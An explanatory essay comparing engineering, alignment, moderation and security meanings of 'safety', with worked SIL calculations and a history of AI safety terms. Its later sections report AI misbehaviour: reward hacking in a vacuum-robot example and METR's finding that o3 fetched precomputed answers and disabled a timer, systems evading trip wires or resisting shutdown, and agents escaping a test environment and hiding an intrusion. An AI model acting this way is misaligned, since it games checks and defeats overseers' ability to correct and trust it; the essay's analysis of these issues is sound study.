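# What "safety" means in engineering, AI alignment, trust and safety, and security

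## What are the four senses of safety, and how can they be compared?

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) use the word "safety" in at least four established senses. Each belongs to a professional community with its own training, documents and idea of a good test. These communities now work on the same products, since one chatbot may be used in a hospital, on a social network and in a government testing lab. People then use the word in a new setting without explaining which sense they mean.

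In industries such as nuclear power, aviation and car-making, engineers who write and apply safety standards call a system safe when the remaining risk of injury or damage is tolerable (the engineering sense). Alignment researchers try to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. They call an AI system safe if it does not cause severe harm through goals or behaviour its makers did not intend (the alignment sense).

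Trust-and-safety teams develop and enforce the rules for acceptable behaviour and content online, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *What We Do*. Safety here means protecting users and the public from abusive conduct and harmful content on a service (the moderation sense). Security agencies guard people, states and computer systems against deliberate attack or misuse (the security sense). They mostly call this security, but not always. The UK government's *Statement on Safety Testing*, from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, lists national security first among the domains that safety tests should cover.

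Dividing safety into four senses is a simplification. The annex to the Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) has three competing definitions of trust and safety alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that some people use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from hackers, while others use it to mean the effect of advanced AI on national security.

### Basic vocabulary

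Most of the arguments concern language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write, translate or summarise. A model is only part of what a customer uses. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve "system" for one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable at a given time, so the models that qualify change over time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power.

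Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. Over-refusal is refusing a legitimate request, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals.

Harm, hazard and risk have exact meanings in engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who write standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. For example, bleach under a kitchen sink is a hazard, and the risk depends on whether a small child lives in the house and how badly swallowing the bleach would injure the child.

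Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applies the distinction between hazard and risk to a language model. Her hazard is a model that generates text with biases that disproportionately harm or benefit particular groups. To express this as a risk, she grades its severity as "critical", because the text might lead to injuries to several people, and its likelihood as "occasional", a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. The grades are illustrative, not measured, but they show that an engineer expects a risk to be stated with both a severity and a likelihood.

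Outside engineering, the terms change meaning slightly. Bengio and colleagues use "hazard" for an event or activity, whereas the ISO/IEC guide has a separate term for that, "hazardous event". Bengio and colleagues also warn that they use "systemic risk" differently from the European Union's AI Act.

### Five questions

Five questions are enough to tell the senses apart:

1. Which harms count?
2. Whom does the protection cover?
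3. What causes the harm: a fault, a system's goals, a user or an attacker?
4. What do assessors judge: a component, a model, a deployed system or a whole platform?
5. What evidence suffices, and where does the threshold lie?

The four communities typically answer like this:

| Sense | Harms | Protects | Cause | Object judged | Evidence and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Injury; damage to property or the environment | Users and bystanders | Faults, design errors, foreseeable misuse | Product or system, over its whole life | Risk assessment showing that the remaining risk is tolerable |
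| Alignment | Severe harm, up to catastrophe | Humanity at large | The system's own goals or behaviour | Model, or an agent built on it | Tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour; no settled threshold |
| Moderation | Abuse, hate, self-harm content, extremism and the like | Users and the public | Other users; now also a model's output | Service, account, post or model output | Breaches of the service's rules; each service sets its own limit |
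| Security | Attack, theft, sabotage, help with weapons | States, populations, the AI systems themselves | A deliberate adversary | System and its defences, or what a model adds to an attacker's abilities | Attempts by skilled testers to break in or misuse it; a judgement about likely attackers |

These are typical answers, and individual authors depart from them. They contradict each other most plainly on the question about causes. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and limits it to settings without an adversary. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". If a chatbot gives a terrorist useful advice on a pathogen, that is a safety failure under the broader definition but only a security problem under the narrower one.

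Engineers and alignment researchers also disagree about the causes of harm. Khlaaf criticizes AI developers for treating a system as safe if it does what its makers intend, because doing what they intend can itself hurt people. In her example, the makers of a self-driving car want it to move into the right lane for a turn. The car could make every turn perfectly and each time violate the safety requirement, which is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

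Khlaaf concludes that alignment should not count even as part of safety, which seems too strong. Makers who intend a smooth turn presumably also intend to avoid a crash, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "misalignment" to cover conflict with society's values and norms as well as with a developer's wishes. Her better argument is that good intentions do not replace a risk assessment, because complex systems produce harms that nobody thought to rule out in the specification.

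Engineers and alignment researchers also differ in when they write safety cases and what evidence they use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers start one when design begins and maintain it until the system is retired. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that alignment researchers mostly write theirs to justify release, arguing that tests have found nothing dangerous. In aerospace, the paper notes, a system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes stayed in the air. The paper acknowledges that some alignment work discusses the earlier stages, though briefly.

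Official definitions of safety tend to be broad enough for all four communities to accept. Rough (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (12 October), quotes the UK government's interpretation of the term as the "prevention and mitigation of harms" from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. The phrase comes from the government's introduction to the Bletchley meeting, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which includes physical, psychological and economic harms, and victims ranging from one person to the whole world. In effect, the definition includes every possible answer to the first three questions and leaves the last two open, so none of the communities can use it to decide whether a particular product is safe.

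Rough also moves easily among the senses. Within a couple of pages, the briefing covers systems that behave as instructed, criminals who use AI for cyberattacks, filters that block harmful content, and a superintelligence that nobody can control. This is fine because the briefing is a survey and each passage makes its meaning clear. The communities overlap in their staff too. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) reports that many trust-and-safety roles resemble jobs in "responsible AI" teams. ISO and IEC, the two bodies behind the engineers' guide, have since published *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025), on managing content and conduct on digital services.

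The same event can also involve more than one sense of safety. Rough recounts that in the summer of 2026, AI agents built on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation, broke into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. An alignment researcher would focus on the agents' behaviour, which caused the incident, while a security officer would focus on the intrusion. Both descriptions are correct, and a response based on only one of them would be incomplete.

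### Ambiguity, disagreement and equivocation

Three different things go wrong with the word "safety", and they need different remedies.

The mildest is ambiguity. A word can have several meanings without causing trouble if people can tell which one a speaker means. Many languages other than English have a single word for safety and security, according to a note in Electropedia (2013), the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission. When ambiguity does cause trouble, a glossary helps. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan (2023), in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, describe compiling one for an industry group. They removed "data protection" and "denial of service", an attack that floods a website with traffic, because privacy and security professionals had already defined those terms.

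Two people could agree on every definition and still disagree about which risks matter, such as whether a research budget should fund work on biased hiring software or on the loss of human control over AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses "Catastrophic Conception" for the view that the field concerns only or mainly catastrophic harm from future AI, and contrasts it with a broader view that includes accidents and misuse of every size.

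For example, before the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, noted that "AI safety" was not an established term and urged the government to define it broadly. The government nominally did so, but focused the meeting on misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international and domestic processes. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, later told a UK Parliament committee that he did think unacceptable bias was a safety risk. Redefining "safety" would therefore not have brought bias into the summit's focus. A rough way to tell a disagreement about meaning from one about priorities is to replace "safety" with each speaker's own definition and see whether they still disagree.

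Equivocation is a fault in reasoning: someone uses one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion seems to follow when it does not. For example:

1. The rule requires safe systems.
2. This model passed a safety test.
3. So it meets the rule.

Suppose the rule applies to hospitals and uses "safe" in the engineering sense of a tolerable risk of injury. The developer tests the model with 1,000 requests for forbidden text, such as hate speech and bomb recipes, and the model refuses 990 of them. If each use of "safe" is replaced with its definition, the argument is that the model meets a rule requiring a tolerable risk of injury because it wrote forbidden text in one per cent of trials. This conclusion does not follow, because the test did not measure the risk of injury.

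If nurses ask the chatbot 10,000 questions a month about drug doses and it gets one answer in 500 wrong, it will give about 20 wrong doses a month. The test contained no questions about doses, so the chatbot's score would be the same if it got half of them wrong.

The argument also needs the premise that a system which rarely writes forbidden text poses only a tolerable risk of injury. That premise is false for the hospital. It could be closer to the truth for a chatbot that teenagers use for company, where text encouraging self-harm may be the main danger, and the test would then have some value. Failing the test doesn't prove that a system is dangerous either, since a model might fail badly and still be harmless inside software that sorts parcels and shows its text to no one. A smaller problem is that the example shifts from "systems" in the rule to "model" in the test, which becomes clear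 when we ask the fourth question.

Published work comes close to this pattern. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) found at least three uses of "AI safety" in the literature on test data: harmful content, resistance to jailbreaks, and whether a model acting with software tools can be led into fraud or leaks of private data. One international testing exercise, which they consider serious work, covered Kiswahili (Swahili) but tested only for fraud and leaks. A reader who concluded that "Kiswahili safety has been evaluated" would be mistaken about hate speech, self-harm and jailbreaks, though the paper does not report anyone making this mistake.

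Feakins and colleagues examine alignment researchers' argument that developers should use safety cases for frontier AI because engineers have used them in dangerous industries, and techniques from those industries are useful for frontier AI. The argument holds only if alignment researchers adopt the engineers' techniques as well as the name. If they adopt none of the techniques, "safety case" changes meaning between the premise and the conclusion, and the engineers' track record doesn't support the conclusion. Every alignment article that Feakins and colleagues surveyed draws on engineering methods or literature in some form, so the fault they found looks more like incomplete borrowing than plain equivocation.

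## What does safety mean in engineering standards?

ISO/IEC's guide for standards writers defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Most people take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which the guide calls a misunderstanding. It advises writers to avoid the word where they can and state the purpose instead, for example by writing "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet".

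IEC 61508 is the main international standard that applies this idea to electronics and software. Its vocabulary part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". This means the same thing, since the guide treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms.

The standard deals with functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. IEC's (2004) basic guide to the standard gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor that cuts the power when the windings get hot provides functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat does not, even though it may protect people against the same hazard. A certificate of functional safety therefore covers only some of the ways a product might hurt someone.

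### Why "tolerable" is a social judgement

The ISO/IEC guide defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Engineers can estimate that a machine will kill one user in a million each year, but whether that risk is tolerable depends on who the users are, what they gain from the machine and what a less dangerous one would cost. The guide's grounds for setting the level include social values, cost-effectiveness, suitability for purpose and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. It also calls for reviewing the level when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable, so a product that was considered safe can become unsafe even if the product itself stays the same.

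Regulators accept different levels of risk for different people. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested limiting the yearly chance of being killed to 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency considers how many people a cancer-causing chemical reaches, so its target for the risk to any one person varies (Billarand, 2022). These numbers come from views about consent, fairness and cost, which can't be found by testing the machine or the chemical.

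### From a hazard to an integrity level

IEC's basic guide works through a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, describes the same method in more detail. In outline, it has six steps:

1. **Equipment under control.** Engineers decide what creates the danger and draw a boundary around it. Here it is the machine and its motor. The choice can be less obvious: for a pedestrian crossing, Fowler picks the flow of traffic, because the traffic endangers the pedestrians and not the other way round.
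2. **Hazard analysis.** They list the ways in which the equipment and its ordinary controls could hurt someone, in normal use, after a fault and under foreseeable misuse. An operator might touch the blade while it is still turning.
3. **Required risk reduction.** They estimate the risk with no protection in place and compare it with the tolerable risk. For the blade, this depends on whether the injury would be a bruise or an amputation, and on whether the operator lifts the cover many times a day or less than once a month.
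4. **Safety function.** They specify what has to happen to prevent the harm. When the cover rises by 5 millimetres, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second.
5. **Safety integrity level (SIL).** They choose one of four grades that state how rarely the safety function may fail dangerously. The blade gets SIL 2.
6. **Verification.** They check that each stage of the design meets the requirements from the stage before, and that the finished system does what the hazard analysis called for. The checks continue through maintenance and modification until someone scraps the machine.

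ISO/IEC puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then warnings and instructions, because guards can fail and users may ignore what they read. Designers are therefore supposed to look first for a design that makes a safety function unnecessary, such as a blade that cannot cut a hand and so needs no interlock.

Each SIL is a band of failure rates, measured on one of two scales. If the safety function has to act no more than once a year (low demand), engineers use the probability that it fails when needed. If it acts more often or all the time, like a controller that keeps a motor below a dangerous speed, they use dangerous failures per hour. The table combines the bands in Fowler with the matching risk reductions in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024).

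| SIL | Low demand: chance of dangerous failure per demand | Low demand: risk divided by | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

The scales stop at SIL 4 because IEC considers that nobody can currently do better with a single system of any complexity.

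Suppose that the pressure in a chemical vessel reaches bursting point 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, and that every burst would be an accident. The tolerable accident rate is 0.00005 a year, or one in 20,000 years. The safety function opens a relief route when the pressure gets too high, and it may fail on at most this share of demands:

0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005

That is 1 demand in 2,000, which lies in the SIL 3 band. But a function that fails once in 1,100 demands is also within SIL 3, and it would allow nearly twice the tolerable number of accidents. Engineers therefore have to keep track of the 0.0005 target as well as the SIL.

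The result also depends on the assumptions. The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *Answers to Examples* does a similar calculation but includes the chance that a failure kills someone, which it puts at one in ten. If only one burst in ten would hurt anybody, the vessel's safety function could fail once in 200 demands, and SIL 2 would be enough. The handbook also divides the tolerable rate among ten sources of risk in the same place. With ten such vessels on the site and every burst counted as an accident, each function could fail only once in 20,000 demands, which is SIL 4. A factor of ten anywhere in the calculation moves the answer by one SIL, and the risk considered tolerable in Britain differs by a factor of ten between workers and the public.

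Verification then shows whether real parts can meet the target. The 61508 Association lists failure rates for a system that closes a valve when pressure gets too high. Dangerous failures that the system's self-checks miss occur at a rate of 0.5 per million hours for the pressure sensor, about 0.02 for the three computer modules together and 2.1 for the valve assembly, or 2.62 in all. If a single chain of these parts gets a full test once a year, a hidden fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average, or 4,380 hours. Multiplying the total failure rate by this time gives a probability of about 0.0115 that the chain is broken when it is needed.

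That is 1 in 87, which only reaches SIL 1 and is 23 times too high for the vessel. The operators could test the chain every 16 days, or the designers could add a second valve, which would help as long as the same dirt or fitting mistake did not disable both valves.

### Random failure, systematic failure and software

The computer modules account for less than one per cent of that total, but the figures cover only random failures, so they don't show that the computer is the most trustworthy part of the chain. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, defines random failures as those that occur at a random time and result from hardware mechanisms that degrade a component. Sticking valves and corroding circuits are examples. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but a large batch fails at a fairly steady rate, so engineers can calculate the probability of failure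 from past counts.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, manufacture or maintenance, and it recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. Software failures are all of this kind, because a program does not wear out. If a programmer types the wrong pressure limit, every copy of the program has the wrong limit from the first day. Adding a second computer that runs the same program does not protect against the error, because both computers use the same wrong limit.

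IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows developers to claim that they have met the target failure rate if they have followed all the standard's requirements, which become more rigorous as the SIL rises. For software, then, "SIL 3" describes how carefully people built the program. Readers could easily mistake it for a measured failure rate because it appears in a table of failure rates.

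Testing can replace some of this trust. To be 95 per cent confident that a function fails no more than once in 2,000 demands, engineers would need about 6,000 consecutive realistic test demands without a failure, which might be feasible with a good simulator. For continuous operation at the upper limit of SIL 3, the same confidence requires about 30 million failure-free hours, or roughly 3,400 years on one machine. The tests would also have to closely resemble real operation, and people who wrote a faulty specification are likely to overlook the same conditions when they write the tests.

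### Cars, and harm without a fault

Zhao (2026) explains in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this safety is not that safety") that ISO 26262, first published in 2011, adapts functional safety to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Unlike a chemical plant, a car meets constantly changing situations and has a driver who may be able to prevent harm when a part fails. The standard therefore replaces the SIL with an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D, the most demanding grade.

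Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales: how severe the injuries would be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Steering that locks at motorway speed would score highest on all three and get ASIL D. Each step down on any scale lowers the grade by one letter, and below A the standard requires only ordinary quality management. Society's judgement about tolerable risk is built into the grading table, where it is harder to see than it was for the vessel, when engineers divided a tolerable accident rate by a hazard rate.

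ISO 26262 limits functional safety to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, so it leaves out hazards that arise without a malfunction. In Zhao's example, a car's perception system has no random hardware fault but is still dangerous because its performance is limited. In a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had not designed the automated system to recognise a vehicle crossing the car's path. On that finding, the car did not malfunction. The driver had also relied on it too much.

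ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers risks that arise when nothing has broken. It defines "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from functions that are inadequate for the situation or from foreseeable misuse. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They address known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive itself, and look for unknown ones through simulation and road tests.

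IEC 61508 arguably already covered this, because IEC's basic guide lists incorrect specifications among the causes of dangerous failure. That cause fits a wrong pressure limit better than a camera system's failure to recognise a lorry. Nobody can write down in advance every way a lorry may look to a camera in rain or low sun, so the specification contains no incorrect sentence to fix. ISO 21448 states this limitation more openly, but developers must still decide when to stop searching for scenarios, which is hard because they cannot count the ones they have not found.

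### Is a reliable system a safe one?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety and reliability are different. A component is reliable if it meets its specification. Safety is a property of the whole system, including the operators and the organisation that runs it, and depends on how the parts interact.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded during the descent, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. Engineers expected such signals from the legs. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software both worked as specified. The opposite case is also common. A train that stops whenever a door sensor gives a doubtful reading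 is unreliable but quite safe.

Leveson's alternative treats accidents as failures of control. In her method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts take each command in the system and ask what would happen if it were missing, wrongly given, badly timed, or applied for too long or too briefly. For the lander, they would list "engine shutdown, too early" before considering whether a part might break. Engineers have partly accepted the criticism, and Zhao lists STPA alongside older methods such as fault trees as a typical safety tool.

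IEC 61508 is closer to Leveson's position than the dispute suggests. IEC's basic guide says that nobody can determine safety without considering the systems as a whole and their environment. Fowler instead blames practice, arguing that some safety assessment in European rail and air traffic management has concentrated on how reliably protective systems work and neglected how much risk they remove when they do work. In his example of a pedestrian crossing, signals that never fail would still be dangerous if they gave an elderly person four seconds to cross a wide road.

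The use of probabilities is still disputed. Leveson objects to assigning them to software and human decisions, and she seems to be right about software, given what the IEC itself concedes. Her argument is weaker against calculating them for hardware, because an operator needs a failure rate to decide how often to test a valve.

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, raises a different objection. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he uses "Safety-I" for the traditional aim that as few things as possible go wrong, and "Safety-II" for the aim that as many things as possible go right. Workers constantly adjust to shortages, interruptions and unclear instructions. These adjustments usually work but occasionally cause accidents, so people who study only the accidents will misunderstand the work and may forbid the improvisation that keeps it safe.

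In 2021 the UK Transport Secretary promoted self-driving cars by citing the figure that 85 per cent of road accidents involve human error. Fowler estimates that human error played a part in about 1,450 of the 1,752 road deaths reported in Britain in the year to June 2019. But Fowler points out that drivers also use their skill to avoid a vastly larger number of crashes, which nobody records. Unless automated cars are as good at avoiding those crashes, deaths could rise sharply even without the human errors.

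Hollnagel's Safety-II is a useful correction to accident statistics but a poor replacement for a risk threshold, because a chemical plant can run well for thirty years and then explode. Leveson rejected Safety-II in a 2020 paper, *Safety III*, partly because she thought Hollnagel had caricatured traditional safety engineering.

### Harms outside the tradition

Engineers developed these methods for machines that can crush, burn or poison people. Lecture slides on IEC 61508 in the University of Edinburgh's *Safety Systems* (2024) state that software can be responsible for harm only through the equipment under control. Such software can include information tools, which IEC's basic guide counts as safety-related if their errors affect safety. A hospital chatbot that gives wrong drug doses would therefore qualify.

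Under engineering safety standards, a hazard analysis would not record a program that rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity, since the program injures nobody and damages no property. The same is true of a program that exposes private messages, spreads false stories about an election or defrauds a pensioner. Psychological harm is a borderline case. "Damage to the health of people" could include depression, but the method needs an event with a rate and a function that prevents it, and a slow decline over months of conversation has neither.

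IEC 61508 only partly addresses deliberate attack. IEC's 2004 guide says that the standard does not cover precautions against unauthorised people interfering with a safety system. The 2010 edition required the hazard analysis to consider malevolent action, as Fowler notes. The third edition (IEC, 2026), on which voting closed on 13 November, again limits its security requirements to that analysis and refers readers to separate security standards. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

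The separation makes sense because the pressure vessel calculation assumes that the danger arises 0.1 times a year whether or not the safety function is working. An intruder would disable the relief route first and then raise the pressure, so the failure rate of 1 in 2,000 would no longer apply. The calculation would also fail if the equipment under control could itself find and exploit weaknesses in its protection. IEC 61508 did not need to address that possibility for motors and valves, but it is central to alignment research.

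## What does safety mean to AI alignment researchers?

Alignment researchers start with the case that IEC 61508 leaves out, in which the equipment can find weaknesses in its own protection. Such a system may cause damage without malfunctioning.

Researchers disagree about how severe a harm has to be to count as a safety problem. For some, safety mainly means preventing human extinction, which they call an existential risk or "x-risk". Others include minor accidents, such as a robot knocking over a vase. Both uses of the word go back to the field's early documents.

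### From "friendly AI" to "AI safety"

In 1994 the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni warned that society would reject autonomous programs unless researchers found credible ways to make them safe. They wanted a formal version of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids robots from harming people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, preferred the word "friendly". In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he used it for systems that benefit people and do not harm them, even once they can make and carry out real-world plans. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, borrowed the word "safety" from engineering. His paper *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013) argues that trying to give machines ethics is a mistake, and that researchers should develop ways to confine and control them.

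According to Quanta Magazine, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide audience. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter on AI that gathered more than 8,000 signatures. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives examples of the research the letter called for. This agenda, which first appeared in 2015, covers unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, as well as machines that surpass people at most mental tasks.

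An engineer would recognise much of the agenda's computer science. Verification is about whether the builders built the system right, validity is about whether they built the right system, security is about tampering by outsiders, and control is about whether people can still correct the system once it is running. Russell and colleagues argue that a non-negligible chance of very capable AI is enough to justify a modest research budget for the more speculative risks, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen.

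The paper that did most to turn this into a technical field came out in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, define an accident as a case where a designer had a certain objective in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". They describe five research problems, using a robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
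- **Reward hacking.** It earns reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to check every item.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Cleaning methods that it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

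Amodei and colleagues say that researchers can discuss accidents without "extreme scenarios" such as a superintelligence with the wrong objective, and that these scenarios tend to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They list privacy, fairness, security and abuse under "related problems in safety" and leave them to others.

### Did researchers choose a broad word to sound respectable?

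David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, thinks the breadth of the term "AI safety" was strategic. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he writes that people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015 and, to make their work look legitimate, stretched it to cover things like "making self-driving cars not crash". He gives *Concrete Problems* as an example. He says the same community later popularised "existential safety" to counter the dilution of "AI safety", which it had earlier found useful.

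Documents from the time support parts of this. Concern about extinction risk did have a bad reputation. Russell and colleagues quote a 2009 panel of AI researchers that reported "overall skepticism" about runaway self-improvement, and they complain that people had called their agenda "anti-AI". The Future of Life Institute also funded some of the work on *Concrete Problems* through a grant to Paul Christiano, a co-author. Krueger was close to these events, since Amodei and colleagues thank him for comments on their draft.

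The dates are less tidy. Yampolskiy was already using "AI safety" in print by 2013, and Amodei and colleagues mention it as a name that the public often gave to work on accidents, so 2015 is at best when the term caught on. "Alignment" is too old to have been a response to the dilution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a research agenda called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* in 2014, and when Russell and colleagues cited it the next year, they still put "aligning" in quotation marks. (Krueger himself only says that "alignment" arose around the same time as "safety".)

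"Existential safety" fits Krueger's account better. The term appears in the title of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), but Krueger wrote that paper with Andrew Critch, so it does little to support his account independently.

Motives are harder to establish. Amodei and colleagues say they avoid talk of superintelligence for the sake of precision, and that their approach should help against both short-term and long-term risks. They could have sincerely believed this and also noticed that avoiding the subject made their work easier to publish. Krueger's account is plausible as a participant's recollection, but the documents cannot show that respectability was the main reason.

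Not all researchers adopted the broad meaning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which Yampolskiy co-wrote, says that AI safety focuses on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly as wide a range of abilities as a human. It then names *Concrete Problems* as the field's landmark paper, although Amodei and colleagues had deliberately discussed ordinary machine learning in it.

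The meaning of "accident" has also narrowed. In 2016, the term included a robot gaming its reward. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from misalignment and uses "misalignment" only for systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent.

Meanwhile, "alignment" became broader. Krueger, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, dates the change to GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French if a user first typed a list of other fruits with their translations, but it did not follow plain instructions. Techniques from alignment research turned models like it into products that anyone could use, and many researchers began to use "alignment" for getting a model to do what people want. Krueger objects that a model can fail at this because it lacks the ability, whereas the original problem was about what the system is trying to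 do. He recently heard a researcher say "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and he thinks the two terms might have been swapped five years earlier.

### How a working system causes harm

Russell and colleagues borrow an example from a standard AI textbook. Designers tell a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot learns to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over.

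Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that an office has 100 grams of dirt on the floor, the container holds 10 grams, and the robot earns one point for each gram it picks up. A robot that cleans the office properly and empties its container into a bin scores 100 points. Another robot fills its container in two minutes, tips the dirt into a heap, sucks it up and repeats this every 30 seconds. In the remaining 58 minutes of an hour it does this 116 times:

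10 + (116 × 10) = 1,170 points

It scores nearly twelve times as much as the robot that does the job, and it leaves 90 grams of dirt on the floor.

In a component failure analysis, engineers examine how each part of a machine could fail and what would happen next. For this robot, they would identify faults worth fixing, such as a worn latch that could spill the container, a blocked filter that could reduce suction, and a faulty sensor that could count dirt that isn't there. But when the robot dumps dirt to earn points, the latch opens on command, the suction works, and the sensor counts the dirt correctly. The engineers would find no failed part, because the mistake is in the scoring rule.

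In engineering terms, this is a systematic failure, like a program with the wrong pressure limit. One important difference is that the harm grows with the robot's competence. A clumsy robot might never discover the trick, and a faster one would exploit it more.

Leveson's method would do better than a part-by-part analysis, because it asks what happens if the system gives a command at the wrong time. An analyst who asks this about the "empty container" command could well think of dirt ending up on the floor. This works as long as there are few commands and people can foresee the effects of each. But agents that write their own programs can combine actions in ways nobody listed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly points out that software safety engineering relies on people having explicitly programmed the system's control structure, while in machine learning much of that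 structure comes from training.

Rewarding the robot for a clean floor instead of collected dirt doesn't fully solve the problem, because the robot then needs some way to measure cleanliness. If it uses a camera, it can earn full marks by covering the lens. Amodei and colleagues suggest defences such as capping the reward, using several measures at once, and adding "trip wires", which are deliberate weaknesses that developers monitor so that they can stop a system that exploits them. They admit that each has gaps. A cap doesn't stop the robot from covering the lens, and a sufficiently capable system might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing something less obvious. If so, the number of times the trip wire went off would no longer measure how often the system misbehaves.

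Russell and colleagues describe a further step in the argument for catastrophe, which is that a system choosing the best actions for almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot finish the task afterwards. It would also have reason to gather information and resources. A capable system with a slightly wrong objective might therefore resist the people trying to correct it. The system would have to pursue its objective consistently across many situations, though it would not have to be malicious. How consistently trained models pursue objectives is an empirical question.

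### Reward hacking in a frontier model

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports tests for this kind of behaviour by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR gave models automatically scored programming and research tasks and checked for runs in which a model raised its score without doing the work. OpenAI's o3, one of the most capable models at the time, did so in 0.7 per cent of runs on a set of mainly software tasks and in 30.4 per cent of runs on a set of AI research tasks.

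In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It searched the running software for the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled a step that the timer needed to measure how long the work took. METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it said no every time. It therefore seems unlikely that o3 did this because it misunderstood the request.

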